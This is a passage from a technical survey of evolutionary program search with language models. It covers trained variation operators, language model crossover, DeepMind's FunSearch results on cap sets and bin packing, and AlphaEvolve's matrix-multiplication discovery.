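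Yan and colleagues leave out the division at the start of a search and later credit a candidate for what it adds to the best score in its group. They also train only a small advisor to pick the idea to try, and have a stronger model write the code. When they trained a small model to do both, it failed to implement complex ideas so often that the reward reflected its coding as much as the ideas. Cost is another obstacle. The earlier systems ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover often used 512 candidates for each training step, and Yan and colleagues say one such step can cost more than an entire economical search.

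A program can also be useful to a search without beating its parent. In *From Search to Signal*, Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) kept CALM's search and changed only its reward. More than 90% of the programs that the search stored for later use had not beaten the best parent in their prompt. The new reward, Search-Value Credit, therefore goes only to programs that the search stores, and its size approximates a program's chance of becoming a parent. Under CALM's rules, the best stored program has a 34% chance of being chosen as the main parent and the tenth best has a 3.4% chance. The reward also counts the chance that crossover picks a program because its idea is unusual.

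To compare the trained operators, Yuan and colleagues gave them the same prompts for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Of the valid programs written by the model trained with CALM's reward, 85% had the same score as the best parent, despite the penalty for this. One reason may be that a copy still gets a higher reward than a crash, so it counts as a success when the rest of its group fails. With the new reward, the share was 7%. The validity rate fell from 96% to 81%, but the share of all replies that beat the best parent rose from 2.9% to 8.7%. A high validity rate can therefore be a sign that an operator trained during a search is staying too close to the parent programs.

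The gains in complete searches were smaller. The table gives the average final result of seven searches per condition, each with 2,000 model replies. The last row is a control that Yuan and colleagues adapted from TTT-Discover, which gives the most weight to exceptionally good programs.

| Reward used in training | Travelling salesman, cost | Vehicle routing, cost | Bin packing, gap | Orienteering, prize |
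|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed model) | 6.222 | 9.14 | 1.38% | 14.84 |
| CALM | 6.216 | 9.17 | 1.22% | 14.80 |
| Search-Value Credit | 6.193 | 8.92 | 0.97% | 14.79 |
| Emphasis on the best programs | 6.216 | 9.01 | 1.00% | 14.79 |

Search-Value Credit had the best average on three tasks, but the fixed model had the best on orienteering, where a higher prize is better. CALM's own reward did little better than no training on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two, a much weaker effect than Huang and colleagues measured with three runs. Chance could explain most of the differences between Search-Value Credit and the other conditions. On the travelling salesman prompts, the control in the last row improved on the best parent more often than Search-Value Credit did, in 12.6% of replies, but its searches ended with longer tours on average. The chance of improvement per call therefore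 only partly indicates how much an operator contributes over a whole search.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the training had improved the operator itself by freezing three models trained with Search-Value Credit and running new travelling salesman searches from fresh populations. All three searches ended with shorter tours than the matching searches with the untrained model, by 0.002, 0.059 and 0.041. Three searches are too few to estimate the average gain precisely, and it could still be zero.

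## Language model crossover: parent programs placed in the prompt

In 2023, Meyerson and colleagues published language model crossover, a method that places several parent programs one after another in a prompt and has an ordinary pre-trained model continue the text. Any new programs in the continuation are the offspring. The method uses neither the diff-trained model that ELM needed nor a commit message to ask for each change.

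The method relies on few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few examples of the desired text instead of describing it. At each step, the software picks k parents at random from the population, joins them with line breaks, samples a continuation from the model, splits it into candidates and discards those it can't parse. Once there are enough new candidates, the evaluator scores them and the selection rule cuts parents and offspring back to the original population size. The basic prompt contains no instruction to combine or change the parents.

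Suppose a search is looking for a rule that decides which job a workshop should do next, with the highest score going first. The prompt might be:

```python
def priority(job):
    return job.value / job.hours

def priority(job):
    return job.value / job.hours + 2 * job.urgent

def priority(job):
    return job.value / (job.hours + job.setup)

def priority(job):
```

The last line opens a fourth function for the model to finish. All the parents divide a job's value by time. One adds a bonus for urgent jobs and another counts setup time, so a plausible continuation has both features:

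```python
    return job.value / (job.hours + job.setup) + 2 * job.urgent
```

The model might instead copy a parent, change the 2 to a 3, or write something that no parent contains, such as dividing by the square of the hours. Classical crossover can also find the combined rule. It replaces a random part of the bonus rule with a random part of the setup-time rule. The two rules' trees have 7 and 5 nodes, so there are 35 possible replacements, and 2 of them give the combined rule. Others give rules such as `job.setup / job.hours + 2 * job.urgent`, which favours jobs with a long setup.

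### Fitting a distribution to the parents

Meyerson and colleagues explain that the method works because language models are trained to predict how a text continues, and the best prediction after a list of similar items is usually another item of the same kind. They therefore expected offspring to improve with better models and with more than one parent in the prompt.

"Language Model Crossover: Variation through Few-Shot Prompting" compares its method with estimation of distribution algorithms, which fit a probability distribution to good candidates and sample new ones from it. The simplest version, for strings of bits, counts how often each position holds a 1. If the selected parents are 1101, 1001, 1110 and 0101, the probabilities of a 1 in the four positions are 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The algorithm then has a 27/256 chance, or about 11%, of generating 1111, which is not among the parents.

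A language model that has read the parents also defines a distribution over offspring, though nobody has written it down. In Meyerson and colleagues' account, an ideal model would find the distribution D that makes

p(D) × p(x₁ | D) × … × p(x_k | D)

as large as possible, and sample from it. The term p(D) is how plausible D is in view of the training data, and each other factor is the probability of one parent under D. Training thus supplies p(D) and the prompt supplies the rest.

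Suppose that training makes "random bits" nine times as plausible as "bits that are 1 with probability 0.9", and that every parent has five 1s and one 0. Such a parent has a probability of 1/64 under the random rule and about 0.059 under the other, 3.8 times as much. It takes two parents to outweigh the factor of nine, since 3.8 × 3.8 is about 14.

To test the comparison, Meyerson and colleagues gave a model sets of six-bit parents and measured the probability it assigned to each bit of the next string. These probabilities moved closer to the simple algorithm's as the number of parents grew. However, their searches used one to seven parents per prompt, and the match is poorest with few parents. *Density estimation with LLMs* (Liu, 2024) gives some independent support. In that study, three families of language models estimated an unknown distribution from data in the prompt much as kernel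 density estimation does. This standard method puts a small hump of probability over each observed value and adds up the humps.

The older algorithms' formal guarantees do not carry over to language models. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, call the resemblance only a bridge for readers who know optimisation, because a language model does not satisfy the assumptions behind those guarantees. One difference is that the order of the parents and the format of the prompt affect a language model's output, whereas the bit-counting algorithm ignores order.

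### Robots from seven programs

Meyerson and colleagues tested crossover on code in Sodarace, the simulated world of ELM's walking robots. They started from seven hand-written programs and compared Python versions of CodeGen with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, placing one, two or three parents in the prompt. As in ELM, MAP-Elites stored the best robots and fitness was the distance covered, here in one second. Each run used 10,000 model outputs. The parents for the first 500 came from the seven programs, and later parents came from randomly chosen cells of the MAP-Elites grid, in random order.

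Runs with more parents generally filled more cells, or niches, and reached a higher quality-diversity score, which is the summed fitness of the best robot in each cell. Larger models did better on both measures and had a slightly higher validity rate. About 30% of the largest model's offspring were valid, or roughly 3,000 robots per run. As with ELM's fine-tuned operator, some of the gains in cells filled and quality-diversity score may come from having fewer invalid offspring.

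The validity rate depended heavily on the layout of the prompt. The group ended each prompt with the line that opens a new make_walker function. Without this line, prompts with one parent produced no valid offspring, and the validity rate for prompts with two or three parents fell by 15%. Several functions with the same name suggest a list that will continue, whereas almost anything could plausibly follow a single function. Reordering the same parents sometimes changed the success rate by more than 50%, so the group randomised the order.

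The experiment supports using several parents rather than one. It included no run with ELM's diff model or with random edits, so it doesn't show how language model crossover compares with either. The effect of model size is also less certain than the main runs suggest. In a shorter test with 1,000 replies and no evolution, the 2-billion-parameter model beat the 6-billion one, and the group could not explain why.

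The same method worked on four other kinds of text with little adaptation. It evolved bit strings towards all 1s, though 16 of 20 runs reached the goal, compared with 20 of 20 for classical crossover. It found equations about as accurate as those of gplearn, a popular genetic programming tool. It also rewrote gloomy quotations as cheerful ones and evolved prompts that made an image generator produce redder, greener or bluer pictures.

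### What the prompt and the training contribute

The equation task directly shows the effect of training. Meyerson and colleagues compared GALACTICA, a model trained largely on scientific papers, with Pythia, a general model of similar size. They built the prompts the same way for both, but Pythia's equations were clearly worse. In the image task, the method beat classical crossover only when the prompt also had a heading describing the goal. Without the heading, the two methods performed about equally.

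Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, measured which parts of a prompt influence the offspring. Six open models wrote optimisation algorithms, each time from a prompt with one parent and its score. For each token of new code, the group traced the model's output back through the network's layers and divided the credit among the prompt tokens, with shares summing to 1. The table gives the average share per token, in thousandths. The strategy instruction is one sentence that asks the model either to refine the parent or to write something different.

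| Model | Parent code | Strategy instruction | Task description | Parent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

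In every model, either the parent code or the strategy instruction had the most weight, and the score had the least. These weights measure influence, not benefit, so a heavily weighted part of the prompt could be making the offspring worse.

Scores can matter more when the prompt includes several to compare, unlike the single score in Huang and colleagues' prompts. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), a model chose training settings for another neural network after seeing earlier choices and their scores. When the researchers swapped the scores among the earlier choices, the model changed one of the settings in 49.6% of its proposals, compared with 14.4% when they sampled again without swapping them. The experiment does not show that the changes were improvements.

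Huang and colleagues then used the influence of parent code to direct a search. Their method starts from a well-known optimisation algorithm and repeatedly asks the model to refine the best program so far or write a new one. Every tenth call, it puts one of five established algorithms in the prompt instead. With 100 programs per run, it had the best average rank of seven search methods in five of six combinations of benchmark and model. The other six started from a simple random search, so the result mostly shows the value of good code in the prompt. Removing the best of the five algorithms made the results much worse. Results were also worse when every prompt, rather than every tenth, contained one of these algorithms, so the refinement steps contributed too.

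Feedback in the prompt may not overcome limits set by training. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and revise them over five rounds. The models used the widely used language CUDA and the much rarer notation TVM IR. On one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct kernels rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The group also posed the task differently in each language, so familiarity may not be the whole cause. In another test, the prompt gave the input size, but the models kept choosing the same few tuning values regardless, which made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been.

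A strong prior also speeds up early progress. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), where a model tuned the settings of a standard classifier, most of the improvement came in the first round. All runs then converged on the same conventional range of settings, regardless of the search rule.

### Offspring follow what the prompt shows

An operator that imitates its examples tends to produce offspring that resemble them. When Meyerson and colleagues filled a prompt with strings close to all 1s, the offspring were also close to all 1s. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model more often repeated a parent exactly. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), on evolving selection rules for genetic programming, warns of the same problem in code, where two very similar parents produce a nearly identical child and the evaluation is wasted. Gurkan and colleagues observed a related narrowing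 when a model edited one program repeatedly.

Imitation can also remove abilities that a model would otherwise show. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini extend a four-line function that converts durations such as "5m" into seconds. With no feedback, the model often wrote a general converter, and its best programs were right on 63% of held-out cases. When each prompt added the same four failed cases, the programs specialised in the formats shown in those cases. The average program's coverage of the other missing formats fell from 5.8% to 0.3%, and accuracy fell to 56%. On a similar task with file sizes, this coverage fell from 43% to 32%, but accuracy rose from 74% to 77%.

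The same tendency lets a search accumulate progress. In those runs, every call started from the original function. When Yang and Shi instead passed on the best program so far, still showing the model four failed cases, accuracy on durations reached 96%. The model kept most of what the parent could already do, and the solved cases dropped off the list of failures, so the next prompt showed different ones. Over seven tasks and four ways of choosing the feedback, passing on the parent raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points. Using the larger GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1 mini to write the revisions brought no clear gain on the three tasks where they tried it.

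The remedy is to control what goes into the prompt. MAP-Elites helps by supplying parents from different cells, though it is unclear how different they should be. In the quotation task, Meyerson and colleagues compared parents from neighbouring cells with parents from anywhere in the grid, and found a significant difference for only one of three quotations, where neighbours did better. Later systems also tell the model what to do with the parents. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes systems that instruct the model to combine the parents' ideas. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) gives a similar instruction, then compares each new program with the stored ones. If the two are too similar, another model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different.

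The order of the parents also gives some control over the offspring. When Meyerson and colleagues listed strings from fewest 1s to most, the model continued the trend, and the offspring tended to have more 1s than with the reverse order. FunSearch, which DeepMind built to search for mathematical constructions, also sorts the programs in its prompts by score.

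## FunSearch: evolving one function inside a fixed program

In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, the model writes only one function, and a person writes the evaluator and the rest of the program, called the program template. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) reports that FunSearch improved on the best known results for several open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects.

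### Cap sets as a programming task

The paper's main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, and each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their numbers are either all equal or all different. For example, 02, 11 and 20 lie on a line. The points 11, 12, 21 and 22 form a cap set, the largest possible in two dimensions. In four dimensions, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game Set. The largest cap set there has 20 points, so at most 20 cards can lie on the table without a valid "set" among them.

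Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at about 3^1600 possibilities, too many to try one by one.

The template turns the problem into a search for a good order in which to add points. Its `solve` function lists all the points, calls `priority` to get a number for each, and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then adds each point to the set in that order, unless the point would complete a line with two points already there. The evaluator's score is the number of points in the final set. The search changes only `priority`, which initially returns 0 for every point.

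Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, points out in the lecture *FunSearch* that this greedy loop can't build an invalid set. Any priority function that runs therefore yields a cap set with a numerical score, so the search can compare even poor functions.

The size of the set depends on the order. If all priorities are equal and the loop takes the points in dictionary order, it ends up with exactly the points that contain no 2. There are 2^n of these, which makes 8 in dimension 3 and 256 in dimension 8. The largest cap set in dimension 3 has 9 points, and this function finds one:

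```python
def priority(element, n):
    x, y, z = element
    return 1 if (x*x + y*y - z) % 3 == 0 else 0
```

The function gives priority 1 to the nine points where z and x² + y² leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The loop keeps all nine because no three of them lie on a line. On a line, the three values of each coordinate are either all equal or 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so they add up to a multiple of 3. If three of the nine points were on a line, the squares of their x-values would add up to a multiple of 3 if x were constant and to 5 if it varied, and the same goes for y. At least one of x and y must vary, because together they determine z. The three z-values would therefore have a sum that leaves remainder 1 or 2, which is impossible on a line.

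### Prompt, islands and clusters

Each prompt starts with a line that names the problem, followed by two stored functions. The lower-scoring one is named `priority_v0`. The higher-scoring one is named `priority_v1`, and its comment describes it as an improved version of `priority_v0`. The prompt ends with the opening line of `priority_v2` and a comment that describes it as an improvement on `priority_v1`, and the model writes the body. The prompt omits the scores, so only the order and the comments show which function did better. It also omits the template's greedy loop and evaluator.

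FunSearch draws four samples per prompt at a temperature of 1. An evaluator runs each sample in isolation, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory on the cap set problem, and discards any program that crashes, exceeds a limit or returns an invalid result. It also rejects a new function that calls an earlier version, since the model could otherwise just call `priority_v1` instead of writing a new solution. In the usual set-up, 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators run in parallel.

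FunSearch keeps its programs on ten islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and their offspring return to it. Every four hours, the software empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters that have the same score on every input, such as the same cap set size in each dimension tested. Many variants of one idea can therefore share a cluster, which keeps them from crowding out other ideas. FunSearch chooses clusters with a softmax over their scores. The temperature T falls from 0.1 towards 0 as the island collects 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1. Even at T = 0.1, a cluster whose score is one point higher is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. On a problem scored in whole points, nearly all prompts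 therefore come from an island's best clusters, which makes the separation between islands more important. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

### A larger cap set in dimension 8

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8 it found one with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, a success takes 35 runs on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 100. The true rate could be from about 1% to 7%.

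Because the result was a program, the researchers could work out how the set is built. The priority function checks whether a point has equal numbers in mirrored positions, such as the second and the last. This check led them to find that the set consists of four groups of 128 points. One group contains the points that have no 0 and have equal numbers in at least two of the three mirrored pairs. The construction resembles the one for the 112-point set in dimension 6, which a mathematician found in the 1970s.

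Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest size grows with the dimension. If c_n is the largest size in dimension n, the growth rate is the number that c_n^(1/n) approaches as n increases. Any cap set gives a lower bound on this rate. The new cap set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is below the bound of 2.2180 that Fred Tyrrell proved in 2022. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions.

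With a similar template for admissible sets, FunSearch found a complete one in 12 dimensions, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of complete sets of this kind have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. The researchers rewrote the template to search only for symmetric sets, a much smaller space. FunSearch then found a complete set in 15 dimensions and a partial one in 24, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Most of the improvement came after people had read the code and changed the search. A conventional solver, run as 1,024 parallel copies for at least 50 hours each, could not complete the 12-dimensional set even with constraints designed by hand.

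Raising the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed cap set about 2.7 times as large in 1,000 dimensions. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains. Others have since raised the lower bound further. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reached 2.2203 with a variant in which the model marks parts of its program as adjustable and lists several options for each. Ordinary software then tries combinations of the options, so one model call can yield many candidates. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved a bound above 2.2292 with a mathematical construction instead of an evolved program. In dimension 8, *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (Karapetyan and Karapetyan, 2026) still gives 512 as the best known size.

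### A million unreliable calls

The last improvements came slowly in the search for the 15-dimensional admissible set, which has 3,003 vectors when complete. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) reports the best run's progress, based on figures from one of FunSearch's developers.

| Model calls | Vectors missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
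| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap, or nearly one vector per call. The last 75 vectors took 1.64 million calls, or one per 22,000. Almost every call failed at that stage, and the run succeeded because the evaluator could reject failures with little compute and the database kept the rare improvements.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran each version five times on this set, with up to 2.5 million programs per run. They also tried replacing Codey, the Google code model they normally used, with either StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, or random edits.

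| Version | Runs that completed the set |
|---|---|
| Full system with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| Starting prompt only, no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No template | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank the versions by successes alone, since a system that succeeds 40% of the time has an 8% chance of failing all five. The average set size is better evidence, and it fell most without the template or without evolution. The version without evolution gave the model the same starting prompt every time, so it was plain sampling with a similar number of programs. Without a template, the model had to write code that listed all the vectors in order, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

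The evidence on whether a stronger code model helps is limited. The team chose Codey because it was fast, preferring more samples to better ones, and reported that the choice of model made little difference to the results. StarCoder did somewhat worse than Codey, but the sets it found were still large enough to beat the earlier bound on the growth rate. The team reported no test of a slower, more capable model. Zhai and colleagues later found, similarly, that the capability of newer models mattered little once they followed instructions well, though very small models often ignored the required format, which hurt the search.

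Replacing the model with random edits had a much larger effect. The researchers designed these edits by hand and tuned them to be able to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 vectors short of the complete set, while Codey's best run came within 75 in fewer than 90,000 calls. The random edits still did better than the team had expected, which suggests that the template and the population also contributed to the results.

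The loop was also fairly cheap to run. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, an experiment with two million StarCoder samples takes two days on 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers and costs $800 to $1,400. That is less than a tenth of a cent to generate and evaluate each program.

### Bin packing

FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must immediately put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. The evolved function scores the bins, and the template puts each item into the highest-scoring one. The search started from best fit, a standard rule that chooses the fullest bin with enough room. On 10,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads, best fit used 3.90% more bins than a theoretical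 minimum, and the new rule used 0.32% more. All ten runs of the search produced a rule that beat best fit.

Several of the evolved rules put an item into the fullest bin only if doing so leaves almost no space. Otherwise they choose a bin with plenty of room left. This avoids gaps too small for any later item, such as a gap of 19 when the smallest item is 20.

The gains did not carry over to other kinds of items. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit ranked first overall, while FunSearch's Weibull rule used the most excess bins on every dataset, including one with a different Weibull distribution. The search had scored that rule on only one distribution, so it did not select for performance on others.

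In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) reduced the strategy to a rule with two thresholds. The rule puts each item in a bin where almost no space would remain or, failing that, in one where plenty would remain, and opens a new bin if neither exists. Tuned on a laptop in minutes, it used 0.12% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the distribution for which FunSearch had evolved its rule. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find this one.

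Herrmann and Pallez also dispute Romera-Paredes and colleagues' claim that the evolved programs tend to be easy to interpret. The Weibull rule has only a few lines, but one of them subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to discover that the rule avoids leaving gaps below about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. The programs for cap sets and admissible sets were more informative, since reading them led to new mathematics.

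### Programming contests

Specialising in a few inputs does no harm if only those inputs count, as in Hash Code, a former Google contest in which teams received optimisation problems with their exact input files and submitted outputs. In the DeepMind report *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (December 2024), Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues applied FunSearch to all eight online qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. They wrote a greedy program for each problem, usually about 200 lines long, and used FunSearch to evolve the program's scoring function with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model without special training for code.

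The results would have placed in the top 1% of teams in every round and ahead of the best team in five, while the greedy programs alone never reached the top 1%. After only two hours of evolution, which produced about 10,500 programs on average, the scores would still have qualified for the final in six of the eight years. The researchers ran these tests after the contests, so Gemini's training data may have included related code. However, Gemini received only the team's own program and earlier scoring functions, and most of the best solutions took a chain of at least 10 to 30 improvements, so it probably did not just reproduce them from its training data.

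### How much the result proved

In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) predicted that generating algorithms with language models would become common practice for many problems in science and industry, and planned to extend the method to pressing challenges in society. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saw essentially no reason to expect that FunSearch would help with such challenges. Davis found the mathematical results moderately interesting but not clearly more important than earlier achievements of AI in mathematics, such as the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, though Davis acknowledged having limited knowledge of the field. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call their results the first discoveries a language model made on established open problems, but also write that their lower bound is still far from the upper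 bound.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that measures degrees of improvement, and a template with one part to evolve. They give theorem proving as an example outside its scope, because it is unclear how to score a partial proof. Davis largely agrees, but suspects that the method works only under these conditions, and adds the condition that some function of the required form must solve the problem, which is rarely known in advance. Davis also asks how many other problems the team tried without success. The paper doesn't give this number, so its success rates apply only to problems on which FunSearch is known to work.

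Davis's main objection is that a model given only two functions and asked for a third shows little mathematical understanding, and that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use it in this set-up. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model uses little context about the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". But Davis goes too far in claiming that the model is never told what the problem is, because the paper's example prompt names cap sets in its first line, though it does not include the fact that a greedy loop will use the priorities. More information might have helped, since Zhai and colleagues' searches reached much better results when they added a hint about which positions in a vector to compare.

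The two sides also disagree about why the method works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch favours short programs and that structured problems tend to have solutions that a short program can describe. Davis replies that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, though it would take impossibly long. Shortness alone therefore can't explain the result. FunSearch's time limit rules out such a program, so the method at most favours programs that are both short and fast.

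Davis expected FunSearch to be among the least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics. By June 2026, according to Fawzi, the general approach was very widely used and had helped with hundreds of mathematical problems through AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's later system. Fawzi still lists much the same conditions for success: a fast evaluator with a graded score, a problem that is hard to search, and a solution that a short program can describe.

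## AlphaEvolve: editing whole programs against automatic evaluators

FunSearch evolves one short Python function at a time and may need millions of model calls. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, edits programs of up to several hundred lines in any programming language and often needs only a few thousand calls. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how the system works and its results in mathematics and in Google's own computing systems.

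### From prompt to stored program

To set up a search, a user writes an evaluator and a starting program. The evaluator may return several scores, with higher always better. In the starting program, special comments mark the code the model may change, which can include several functions or a whole file. The starting program has to run, but its functions can simply return constants.

At each step, the software picks one program from its database as the parent and several others as inspiration. It lists them with their scores in a prompt that instructs the model to improve the parent. The model edits one program after reading others, so the operator falls between mutation and crossover. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the software picks among these at random to vary the replies. The model can also write extra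 instructions for later prompts. The software keeps these instructions in a second database and evolves them alongside the programs.

In an example from the white paper, the task is to improve a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt includes an earlier program with an accuracy of 79.6% and the parent program with 86.2%. The model outputs an explanation that the network has only three blocks and could be larger, followed by proposed edits.

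The model writes each edit as an exact copy of the lines to change, followed by their new version. The software finds the copied lines in the parent program and replaces them with the new ones. In the example, one edit replaces the three blocks with six. Another replaces `optax.adam(learning_rate)` with `optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)`, a training method that also keeps the network's weights small. Changing two lines of a 500-line file this way takes a few lines of output instead of 500. But if the model miscopies the old lines, the software can't find them and discards the edit. For short programs, users can tell the model to write all the code instead.

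Novikov and colleagues combined two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, which lets the search try many ideas, while the slower and stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally provides better ones.

Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer candidates than FunSearch, it can use far more computing time on each, up to about 100 hours. The user can arrange the tests by difficulty, so that only candidates with promising results on the easy tests go on to the hard ones. Suppose the full test takes 10 hours, and a 6-minute test rejects 95% of candidates. Evaluating 1,000 candidates then takes 600 hours instead of 10,000. However, the short test may reject a program that does badly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

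Spreading each evaluation over many machines can also speed up the search, because the search can't build on a program until the evaluator has scored it. If an evaluation takes 10 hours, a chain of 15 improvements takes at least 150 hours, even if the system tests many other candidates in parallel.

The database stores programs with their scores and outputs. Novikov and colleagues describe its algorithm only as inspired by MAP-Elites and island models, without specifying details such as which traits define the grid. When users cared about only one score, optimising others as well often improved it, perhaps because programs that excel on different measures have different structures and give the model more varied examples.

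### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed one at a time on matrix multiplication, where the goal was to find faster methods, and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. On both tasks, results got worse when every prompt contained the same starting program, so that nothing evolved, or when prompts lacked background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse without the evolved instructions, with only a small model, or when the model could change only one function. Novikov and colleagues call all these effects significant but show them as curves, based on three runs each, without stating their sizes.

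*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, 2025) compares a strong model with a cheaper one on a problem about the overlap of a function with its own mirror image. The cheaper model cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. It needed about twice as many calls, so it reached the same result for roughly a seventh to a fifteenth of the price. Beating the best published bound cost a few dollars.

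The strong model has the advantage when evaluation takes a lot of compute, because making twice as many calls to the cheap model also doubles the evaluator time. The cheap model also fell further behind on harder problems, and on one of them it never found the most elaborate constructions. However, runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but add variety.

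They also varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. With 20, the search passed the published bound much sooner but used more model calls in total, presumably because calls running at the same time can't build on each other's results.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that works for ordinary numbers with fewer multiplications. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1.

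Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works recursively on blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 4^10 (about a million) rows, ten levels of recursion take 48^10 multiplications instead of 49^10, which is 19% fewer.

Every method of this kind is a list of R steps. Number the entries of the two matrices a_1 to a_16 and b_1 to b_16, and the entries of their product c_1 to c_16. Step r multiplies a weighted sum of the a's by a weighted sum of the b's, and each c is a weighted sum of the R results:

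m_r = (Σ_i u_ri a_i) × (Σ_j v_rj b_j), and c_k = Σ_r w_rk m_r.

The method is correct if Σ_r u_ri v_rj w_rk equals 1 whenever a_i b_j belongs in c_k, and 0 otherwise. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. With 48 steps and 48 weights per step, there are 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknown weights.

The usual numerical approach starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the total error. AlphaEvolve evolved the program that makes these adjustments. The evaluator ran each candidate from many random starting points on several matrix sizes. It recorded the smallest number of steps for which the candidate found a solution, and the share of starting points that reached this number. The second score let the search reward programs that succeeded more often, even if they did not yet succeed with fewer steps.

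The successful program came from a chain of 15 mutations. Among other things, they added random noise to the weights, a penalty for large weights, and a penalty for weights that were not multiples of one half. The last penalty started at zero and grew during the run, so the program could explore freely at first and then settle on simple numbers. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the 4,096 equations, so a solution had to be exact. Anyone can confirm it by repeating the check. The result uses 48 multiplications with complex weights and works for both real and complex matrices.

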